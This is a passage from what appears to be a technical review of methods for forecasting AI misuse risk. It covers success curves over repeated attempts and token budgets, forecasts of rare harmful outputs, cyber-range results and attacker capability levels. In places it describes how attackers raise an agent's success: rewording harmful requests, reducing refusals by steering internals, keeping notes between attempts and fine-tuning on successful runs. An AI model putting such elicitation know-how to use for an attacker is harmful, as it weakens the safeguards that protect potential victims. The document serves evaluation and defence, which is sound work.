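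Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between more tasks and more attempts at each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total and true values of α = 0.4 and β = 4, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. That result helps only if 1,000 suitable tasks exist. Evaluators using a cybersecurity test with 40 challenges will have to use their budget for more attempts at each challenge.

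How far the extrapolation can go is less certain. Under any Beta distribution, success approaches 100% as attempts increase, because no task has a p of exactly zero. Some tasks may really be impossible, for example because a filter blocks every harmful answer. If a share π of tasks is impossible, the curve becomes

s(N) = (1 − π) × [Beta curve for the remaining tasks]

and levels off at 1 − π. This is the old question of Littlewood and colleagues, whether unlimited effort makes a breach certain, and 100 attempts can't settle it. A task with a p of zero and one with a p of one in 10,000 give the same result, no successes, in 99 tests out of 100. Feng and colleagues include the extra term in an appendix but didn't use it in their main forecasts, none of which went beyond 1,000 attempts. A forecast for a million attempts would depend almost entirely on what the modeller assumes about π.

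### Forecasting rare outputs

An AI company that handles billions of requests faces a related problem. No single request may be likely to produce a dangerous answer, but one of them eventually might. If request i does so with probability p_i, the chance of at least one dangerous answer from n different requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

The same formula covers an attacker who tries many different wordings of one request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p_i the "elicitation probability", a term unrelated to elicitation effort. They use a sample of a few hundred requests to try to forecast the highest p_i among tens of thousands, because much of the risk often comes from the few most effective requests.

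Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises at the top end. They fit that line to only the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, for example, the p that only one request in 90,000 would exceed.

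To test this, they had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A comparison method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

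The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. If 72% of forecasts miss by no more than one order of magnitude and the average miss is 1.7, the other 28% must miss by at least 3.5 on average. The method is usually useful but occasionally very wrong, which is perhaps to be expected when fitting a line to ten points. For the chance of at least one dangerous output across all the requests, forecasts based on 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

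In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, rather than counting dangerous answers. This takes a single calculation per request but understates the danger, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per request and looked for a revealing keyword. The average error in the highest p was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities in that test were much larger and so easier to measure.

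Sampling is expensive when p is tiny. At one in 10,000, a test of 500 answers will record nothing 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get round this with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collect answers from this altered version, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

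probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

A harmful answer that the altered model writes a thousand times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a success. The average of these weights over all the samples, counting harmless ones as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's p.

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak added, and compared the results with 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for comparable accuracy, and could estimate a p of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The ordinary samples are an imprecise benchmark at that level. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000, a rate of 0.1%, leave a 95% interval of 0.048% to 0.18% (the paper misprints the upper end as a number below the lower end).

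When each model gave only its single most predictable answer, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 ordinary samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Olmo may be unable to answer the other 82% harmfully, or it may do so too rarely for 10,000 samples to show it.

Importance sampling requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model. It also estimates the chance of a single harmful answer, as judged by another AI model, not the chance of a completed attack. An agent's run through a network involves many actions and responses. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to multi-turn conversations but haven't tested it.

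### What a test with no successes rules out

Importance sampling is rarely available for a realistic cyberattack, and evaluators often end up with a plain zero. Suppose a model fails all 60 runs at a task. The data are compatible with a p of zero, but also with any p small enough to make 60 straight failures unsurprising. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that run of failures has a 5% chance:

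(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

When a test produces no successes, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt is roughly three divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is at the upper limit of 4.9%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.951¹⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The test therefore does not rule out near-certain success for an attacker who makes somewhat more attempts than the evaluator did.

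The 99.3% is the highest figure that the test does not rule out, not an estimate, and the true figure may be zero. It also applies if the 60 runs were single attempts at 60 randomly chosen tasks. The 4.9% is then a limit on the average p. For a given average p, success over many attempts is highest when all tasks have the same p, so variation between tasks can only lower the figure.

If n runs all fail, the upper limit on the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.05^(N/n), which depends only on the ratio of N to n.

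| Failed runs in the test | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on success over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.051% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is no more than 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many runs as the attacker. If the attacker makes 100 runs, the evaluator needs about 5,840. Those would cost about $22,000 at Irregular's $3.81 a run, which is affordable, but over $230,000 at $40 a run.

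Results on similar tasks can narrow the range with fewer new attempts. Suppose earlier tests suggest that p follows Beta(0.2, 3.8) across tasks of this kind. After 60 failures on a new task, the distribution for that task becomes Beta(0.2, 63.8), with a mean of 0.3%, and the expected chance of success over the next 100 attempts is about 17%. The drop from "up to 99.3%" to "about 17%" comes entirely from assuming that the new task belongs with the old ones. If the task is unusual, such as the first of its kind that the evaluators have built, the wider limit is more appropriate. This calculation is the same whether the spread of p represents chance or ignorance, but the distinction matters once a model adds up many campaigns.

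### When attempts affect one another

All these formulas assume that each task has a fixed success probability p and that attempts are independent given p. Attempts that share a cause of failure violate this assumption. Suppose an attacker's tools work on half of all days and fail completely on the others, and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time when the tools work. The long-run success rate is 5% per attempt, but 100 attempts on a single day have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. The calculation for this one task is the same as for a set of tasks of which half are impossible.

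The wording of a request can also be a shared cause. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. The rewrites often shifted p by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5 7B's p went from 0.02% in the original wording to 45% in the worst rewrite. On a sample of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites. Repeating one wording 100 times therefore estimates p only for that wording. An attacker who changes the wording every time draws a new p with each attempt, and will on average succeed sooner than one who repeats a wording picked at random.

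Angell and colleagues also used these rewrites to predict the worst p among unseen requests, and the predictions were good. They fitted on a random 30% of the rewrites and checked on the other 70%, so most of the "unseen" requests were probably rewordings of ones used for fitting. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works for requests on new subjects.

Learning works in the opposite direction. If attempt j succeeds with probability p_j, given that the earlier ones failed, the formula becomes

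s(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% per attempt and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every failure, as the attacker rules out ideas and fixes mistakes, the chance of succeeding within 50 attempts is 83%. It would be 39.5% if the chance per attempt stayed at 1%. Feng and colleagues assume independent attempts throughout, and Jones and colleagues say that they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's responses.

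The modeller can find some of these problems in test logs, starting with the number of successes on each task. With 20 attempts per task and an average p of 5%, about 36% of tasks should show no successes if all tasks have the same p, 68% under Beta(0.2, 3.8) and 95% if every task has a p of zero or one. Feng and colleagues compared their success counts with the fitted Beta distribution. Nine of their twelve combinations passed the statistical tests, one was marginal and two failed. They attributed the misfits to borderline results or to too many requests with a p near zero or one, a sign that the set mixes distinct groups. The marginal combination also had the 6-point forecasting error. When a fit fails like this, the modeller can add a share of impossible tasks or fit the groups separately.

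Tasks that differ in difficulty and attempts that share a fault both produce too many zeros, so success counts alone can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to repeat the same task in several sessions, each with fresh accounts and a newly built test environment. If one session yields eight successes in 20 attempts and the next yields none, the difference comes from the sessions, not the task.

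Evaluators can check for learning by comparing the first and second halves of the attempts. If p is constant on each task, both halves should have the same success rate. A higher rate in the second half points to learning, or to some other change during the test. This comparison needs the same number of attempts at every task. If the evaluator stops at the first success, the later attempts are only at the hard tasks, so the success rate falls even though p hasn't changed on any task. Evaluators can also fit the curve to the first 20 attempts and compare its forecast for 100 attempts with the actual results. Results well above the forecast suggest learning, and results well below it suggest a ceiling or a shared fault.

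But most tests start every run with no memory of the others, as the ransomware specification does, so their logs can't contain any learning from one run to the next. To measure that learning, an evaluator needs a second set of runs in which the agent or its operator keeps notes between attempts.

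## Measuring how success grows with computing budget and elicitation

So far, more effort has meant more attempts of the same kind. An attacker can also let each attempt run longer, or improve the agent with better tools, prompts or training. Either change alters p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Evaluators can't calculate the size of the change from results at a single setting, so they have to measure success at several budgets and with several elicitation methods.

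### Building a curve from runs that stop

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent five runs at a task and stops each run at 10 million tokens. One run succeeds after 0.8 million tokens, another after 6 million, and three are still working at the limit. The share of runs that have succeeded is zero up to 0.8 million tokens, 20% from there to 6 million, and 40% from 6 million to 10 million. For any number of tokens t up to the limit,

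S(t) = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

Over many tasks, the steps merge into a fairly smooth curve, which research papers call a cumulative success curve or an inference scaling curve ("inference" means running a trained model). A long run shows what the agent had achieved at each smaller budget, so one set of runs gives the whole curve. Kassianik and colleagues used this shortcut to rescore finished runs at a lower spending limit. It assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit, which may be false if the agent can see its remaining budget.

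Statisticians call the three unfinished runs right-censored, a term common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, apply it to AI agents. They write T for the number of steps an agent needs to succeed, with T infinite if it would never succeed, and C for the limit. When a run reaches the limit without success, we know only that T is greater than C. In the example, the unfinished runs might have succeeded at 11 million tokens or never, so the 40% is the success rate at 10 million tokens and not an estimate of the most the agent can achieve.

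When runs have different token limits, the estimated success rate must be corrected for the runs that stopped early. Suppose ten runs stop at 2 million tokens and ten at 10 million. Two runs in each group succeed within 2 million tokens, and four of the remaining eight long runs succeed later. Dividing the eight successes by 20 runs gives 40%, but this assumes that the eight short runs that reached their limit would never have succeeded. The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard for censored data, calculates the rate in stages. By 2 million tokens, 20% of runs have succeeded, and half of those that continue past that point succeed by 10 million, so the estimate is 20% + 80% × 50% = 60%.

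The method is valid only if the limit does not depend on how a run is going, an assumption that Lotan and colleagues also make. An evaluator who stops the runs that look hopeless violates this assumption. Choosing at random which runs to continue does not, and it saves money. For example, an evaluator could stop every run at 2 million tokens, continue a random quarter of the unfinished ones to 50 million, and count each late success four times. The estimate is correct on average, but noisier than if every run had continued.

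### What larger budgets bought

The widest published comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. The researchers also included earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks. All runs used simple agent software that summarised older text when the model's memory filled up.

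The limits on the five main benchmarks were 5 to 30 million tokens per run, usually well above what other evaluators allow. The table gives the average gain from raising the limit from the top of the usual range to these limits. The last column divides that gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased, so the benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
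|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

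TerminalBench looks nearly flat in the fifth column only because its budget rose by little more than a third. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench stay nearly flat after the adjustment. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because each of its twelve tasks is worth 8.3 points and the gain varied widely between models.

The measured gain from a larger token budget depends on both the lowest and the highest budgets tested. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens therefore misses a large gain, which is already included in the first measurement of an evaluator who starts at 7 or 16 million.

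### Testing for a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues check whether a curve is still rising by measuring its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(limit) − S(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Growth (g) counts as weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. On the capture-the-flag hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, as were all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

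The threshold for "still improving" is low. The capture-the-flag test has 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs per model. One success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.94, just below the threshold, and two exceed it. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model in each feedback condition, one such success gives a slope of 5.5. The result for any one model could therefore be luck, although luck is a less likely explanation for ten out of ten. AISI also reports that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

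The curve can also flatten at the end by chance. Suppose 20 runs are unfinished at 25 million tokens and none succeeds by 50 million. By the rule for tests without successes, the data are compatible with up to 14% of such runs succeeding over that doubling. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs were still active at each budget, as medical researchers do for patients.

### Plateaus that belong to the test set-up

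The SWE-Bench Pro results show why the number of active runs matters. To save money, McFadyen and colleagues had an AI judge end a run if the model submitted at least three equivalent answers in a row. When the model received feedback, 68.7% of runs ended in success, 31.0% ended because of repeated answers, and only 0.3% used all 30 million tokens. The flat end of that curve is therefore weak evidence about what runs would achieve if they continued.

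If the judge ended a run, the calculation counts that run as a failure at every larger budget. This may often be correct, because a model that repeats itself is probably stuck. But an attacker who noticed the repetition would restart the agent or give it a hint, and the curve doesn't account for either.

Other features of a test can flatten a curve in the same way. A limit on commands or time may end runs long before the token limit does. An agent may lose track of its work when its memory fills up, or the model may refuse to continue. A model may also score so close to the test's maximum that it has little room to improve. In AISI's simulated network attack, the oldest of the five models levelled off at a low score and the newest near the maximum, so the test's maximum can explain only the newest model's plateau.

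Some plateaus seem to come from the agent itself. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents trying to improve another AI model through further training. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder problems, extra tokens refined the agent's original strategy but did not lead it to a better one. This result applies only to the agents as tested, since different instructions might have suggested a better strategy.

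A plateau measured on one model is also weak evidence about its successors. According to AISI, many models before November 2025 levelled off quickly on cyber tasks because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. Recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

Readers can rarely check any of this in published results. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on their benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no limit on the number of turns.

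### Late successes on cyber tasks

About 8% of AISI's self-contained cyber tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. An evaluator who capped runs below 10 million tokens would have recorded a zero for all of them. Most criminals could afford these budgets, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. A modeller can extend such a line slightly beyond the data, but not indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%.

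Longer tasks need more tokens. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent used to complete it with the time a skilled human would need. Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person 20 times as long needs roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved, some of which may need more tokens than any agent had, so the true relationship could be steeper.

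The token limit also affects estimates of time horizons. AISI estimates that the best models' time horizon on its cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite AISI described in May 2026 took experts 12 hours.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent attacks over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps ending with the theft of protected data, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in later tests with up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed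 a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before.

With only ten runs per model, the 95% confidence intervals on The Last Ones are 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5, so the results don't establish which model is better. The networks were also small and undefended, and the agent started with access to them.

AISI expects budgets above 100 million tokens to bring further gains, especially for recent models. But its published curves for the ranges plot the average number of completed steps, which a risk model can't use as a probability of success. An agent that always completes 16 of the 32 steps would score 50% without ever stealing the data. The modeller needs the share of runs that complete every step, or a separate success rate for each step given that the agent has reached it.

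### Reach, efficiency and reliability

When a newer model's curve lies above an older one's, the difference can come from several sources. McFadyen and colleagues split it into three:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two runs.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs in which it solves them.

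The comparison of models covered six benchmarks and excluded the cyber range because it is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, including the capture-the-flag tasks.

The three gains help different attackers. Greater reach matters most to an attacker with a large budget, who may now succeed at a step that would previously have failed no matter how many times they tried. Reliability matters most to an attacker who gets only one try. Efficiency helps poorer attackers by lowering the cost of attacks that were already possible.

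The definition of reach is too strict for a risk model because, like the cutoff Murray and colleagues use for solved tasks, it leaves out attacks that work only occasionally. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, a test of five runs has a 92% chance of producing fewer than two successes, and the task will then count as out of reach. But an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once. Modellers should therefore use the success counts themselves.

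Newer models did better on average, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An attacker can still use the older model, so the curve for each step should come from whichever model available to that attacker performs best on that step.

### Telling the model whether it was right

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised success by 25.2 points when the software told it whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three benchmarks, this feedback had no clear effect on whether the model eventually succeeded, although on TerminalBench the model made most of its gain within 5 submissions with feedback and needed up to 14 without it.

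In both of AISI's cyber tests, the model received feedback when it succeeded. This is realistic for many cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell whether a program has broken into a system. But an attacker who follows an AI system's laboratory instructions may learn only weeks later that the instructions were wrong, if at all.

Without feedback, the scoring rule also matters. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even though neither the model nor a user would know which one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. The lower figure suits an attacker who has to act on one answer and can't check it.

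### One long run or several short ones

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long run or divide them among several. If F(t) is the chance that a single run solves the task within t tokens, then k independent runs that share a total of e tokens equally succeed with probability

1 − [1 − F(e/k)]^k

Suppose one run of 50 million tokens succeeds half the time. Five independent runs of 10 million tokens are more likely to produce at least one success if each has more than a 13% chance. At 20% each, at least one succeeds 67% of the time, and at 10% each, only 41%. If a task always takes more than 10 million tokens, none of the five short runs can succeed.

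McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. At the highest total budget, splitting the tokens across ten runs raised success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The short runs overtook the long one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on the exam and 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro, where each run needs time to read and change the code.

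The comparison probably favours short runs somewhat, because the judge ended many long runs before they had used their budget. Newer models gained less from dividing the tokens among short runs. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to decide when to stop a run and start a new one. It rates solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If an agent draws ten times as many independent solutions, the best of the larger batch beats the best of the smaller one at ten-to-one odds, so independent sampling gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A long run is worth continuing while it gains faster than independent sampling. In tests of four agent systems on four benchmarks, the rate of gain peaked and then declined as runs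 grew longer. The paper uses the last point at which the two rates cross to choose the number and length of runs.

For a risk model, the effort axis should be the total number of tokens across all runs, divided among runs in the way that works best at each total. An attacker who can't risk a failed attempt is an exception, because dividing the budget among more runs creates more chances of detection.

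### Elicitation as a second axis

An agent that can hold 200,000 tokens in memory can't make good use of a 50-million-token budget unless it can summarise or store earlier work. How much a larger budget raises success therefore depends on elicitation, and a curve over tokens alone describes only one elicitation setup.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker could improve an agent with eight GPU-hours of computing (less than $36) and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, and tested the agent on 36 hacking tasks from a competition for high-school students. They tried five methods: more attempts, longer runs, better prompts, further training and a redesigned workflow.

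The best method raised the success rate from 58% for a single attempt to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Part of that gain comes from having several attempts. The $36 budget appears to cover all 36 tasks, or about $1 per task. This is an early result on an easy test with an older model, and the same $36 might buy much more or much less with a current one.

The best method let the agent learn between attempts, which most tests do not allow. After each failed run, the model wrote notes on what to stop doing and what to try next, and the software added them to the next prompt. Eight GPU-hours allowed at most 15 such attempts or 33 ordinary ones. The 15 attempts with notes still solved more tasks, so a curve based on independent repeats would have underestimated this attacker.

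Further training had a more mixed effect. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from a separate set of practice tasks. Five passes through these runs improved its results on the test tasks. Ten passes raised its success on the first attempt at the practice tasks but lowered it over many attempts, because the model's solutions became too similar. The best elicitation method can depend on how many attempts the attacker will make.

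It also depends on how many targets the attacker has, because training mostly needs to be done only once. In this experiment, training left enough computing for only three attempts per task. If the target changes after a failed attempt, notes in the prompt from earlier failures help little, and preparation becomes more useful. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing targets that change after a failed attempt separately from those that don't.

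### A measurement procedure

1. **Set the highest budget by what the richest relevant attacker could spend.** If the evaluator can't afford that much, human completion times give a rough idea of which tasks the lower limit will cut off.
2. **Run every task several times up to that limit.** Record the tokens used at each success and the reason every other run ended. Where full-length runs cost too much, continue a random share of the unfinished ones and weight the results.
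3. **Plot success against total tokens on a logarithmic scale.** Give the number of active runs at each budget, and keep a separate curve for each task so that later calculations can allow for differences in difficulty.
4. **Test the last doubling of the budget.** Report the gain with a confidence interval. If success is still rising, increase the limit or describe the final figure as a lower bound. If it is flat, read the transcripts of failed runs and remove any limit that ended them early.
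5. **Vary the elicitation method.** Change the agent software, allow notes between attempts, and compare long runs with short ones. Develop the improvements on practice tasks and measure them on others, as Wei and colleagues did, because otherwise the gain may apply only to the tasks used for tuning.
6. **Report the highest budget and every method tried, including those that failed.** State the one-time cost of each method separately from its cost per attempt.

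Suppose this procedure gives a success rate of 31% at 50 million tokens, up from 28% at 25 million. A modeller can enter 31% for an attacker who can afford one such run with the same tools. For an attacker with ten times the budget, 31% is a lower bound. The modeller should enter a range above 31%, wide enough to allow for elicitation methods that nobody has tried.

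## Drawing a separate curve for each type of attacker

Attacker types differ in how far along the curve they go as well as in how high it is. An intelligence agency can keep going for a year where a hobbyist gives up after a weekend. A risk model therefore needs two things for each attacker type: a curve s(e), and a distribution f(e) of the effort that attackers of that type spend before they stop. The average success probability of their campaigns is

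∫ s(e) f(e) de

This is the height of the curve at each stopping point, weighted by the share of campaigns that stop there.

### Five levels of attacker

Murray and colleagues use a scale from a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft. The scale has five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. The table shortens their definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full.

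| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees |
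| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. A skilled hacker who sends one crude attack to thousands of companies is working at OC1. The leading cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A modeller therefore has to count the operations at each level instead of assigning each organisation to a single level.

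The definitions of the levels cover people, time, money and access, which is enough to mark roughly where the effort axis ends for each level. They leave out motive, patience and tolerance of detection. Motive and patience affect how far along the curve an attacker goes. A ransomware gang and a terrorist organisation can both operate at OC3 and face much the same curve. The gang will probably drop a company that resists for two weeks, because it can get as large a ransom from another, while the terrorists may want only one target and keep trying for months. Tolerance of detection changes the shape of the curve. If a spy service abandons an operation at the first alarm, its curve levels off early, as in the earlier calculation where a noticed failure ends the campaign. A gang that no police force can reach may be able to carry on after it is detected.

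RAND also asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each way of stealing a model is at each level. Each rating combines three judgements, so it can't be converted directly into a success probability: whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of trying. A modeller who multiplies the rating by a separate estimate of willingness counts willingness twice. Each rating also describes whichever attacker at that level is best at that method. At OC3 that may be an employee for one method and a criminal gang for another, and no real attacker has the strengths of both.

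RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification. It works best when skill, time and money rise together, and AI makes them less closely linked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the target administrator credentials in a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. An OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for five such runs. But AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no human was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. An amateur with an ordinary account has a lower curve, and how much lower depends partly on how long the safeguards delay them.

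### Counting safeguards as lost time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works out that effect for one attacker type, a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. No RAND level fits this person, who has more money than an OC2 operation and less skill than an OC1 operation. The paper defines a campaign, which it calls an "attempt", as more than two weeks of work towards a large-scale harm.

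Effort in their model is time. A "time-cost curve", p(t), gives the probability that a campaign succeeds if the novice spends time t on it. The "willingness to pay" distribution, f_T(t), describes how long novices keep going. There are three curves:

- p_none(t) applies when no AI assistant is available.
- p_pre(t) applies when novices have an unprotected model that answers every request.
- p_post(t) applies when the same model has safeguards.

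With *a* campaigns a year and average damage D per success, the yearly risk in each situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

using the curve for that situation. The uplift from the protected model is R_post − R_none.

Experts estimate *a*, D, f_T and p_none from their knowledge of the threat, and p_pre with the help of capability tests. Nobody has to guess p_post, because the model derives it from p_pre. This is the paper's equation 4:

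p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the assistant has fulfilled so far, and Q is the number per day that a novice would make to an unprotected model, so r/Q is the number of days the same work would take without safeguards. E(r) is the number of extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. With safeguards, a novice reaches the same stage of the work, with the same chance of success, E(r) days later. On a chart, each point of the unprotected curve moves to the right by E(r).

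The developer measures E(r) with a red team, people it pays to attack its system. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. Each answer is scored from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Account bans would constantly interrupt the test, so the developer only tells members when it would have banned them, and adds to their time the delay for getting round a ban, which it measures in a separate test. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more skilled than the novices, so that any error overstates the risk.

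Equation 2 in the paper is meant to give the risk without an AI assistant, but it uses p_pre, the curve for the unprotected model, where the paper's definitions call for p_none. This must be a misprint. Anyone who uses the formula as printed will get the wrong uplift, possibly with the wrong sign.

### An invented case

Suppose novices run 50 campaigns a year. Of these, 70% last 30 days, 20% last 60 days and 10% last 90 days. With an unprotected model, a campaign succeeds with probability 0.4% after 20 days of work, 1% after 30, 2% after 40, 5% after 60 and 12% after 90. Safeguards delay novices by half a day for every day of work, so a 30-day campaign contains 20 days of work, a 60-day campaign 40, and a 90-day campaign 60.

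| Campaign length | Share of campaigns | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 60 days | 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| 90 days | 10% | 1.3% | 12% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.30% | 2.9% | 1.18% |
| Successes a year | | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.59 |

For example, the average with safeguards is 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.18%. The uplift is 0.59 − 0.15 = 0.44 successes a year, compared with 1.30 for the unprotected model. With equation 2 as printed, the baseline would be 1.45 and the uplift would be −0.86, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevented attacks.

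The safeguards cut each novice's working time by a third but cut successes by 59%, because this curve keeps getting steeper, so the days lost at the end are the most productive. On a curve that had already levelled off, the same delay would prevent almost no successes.

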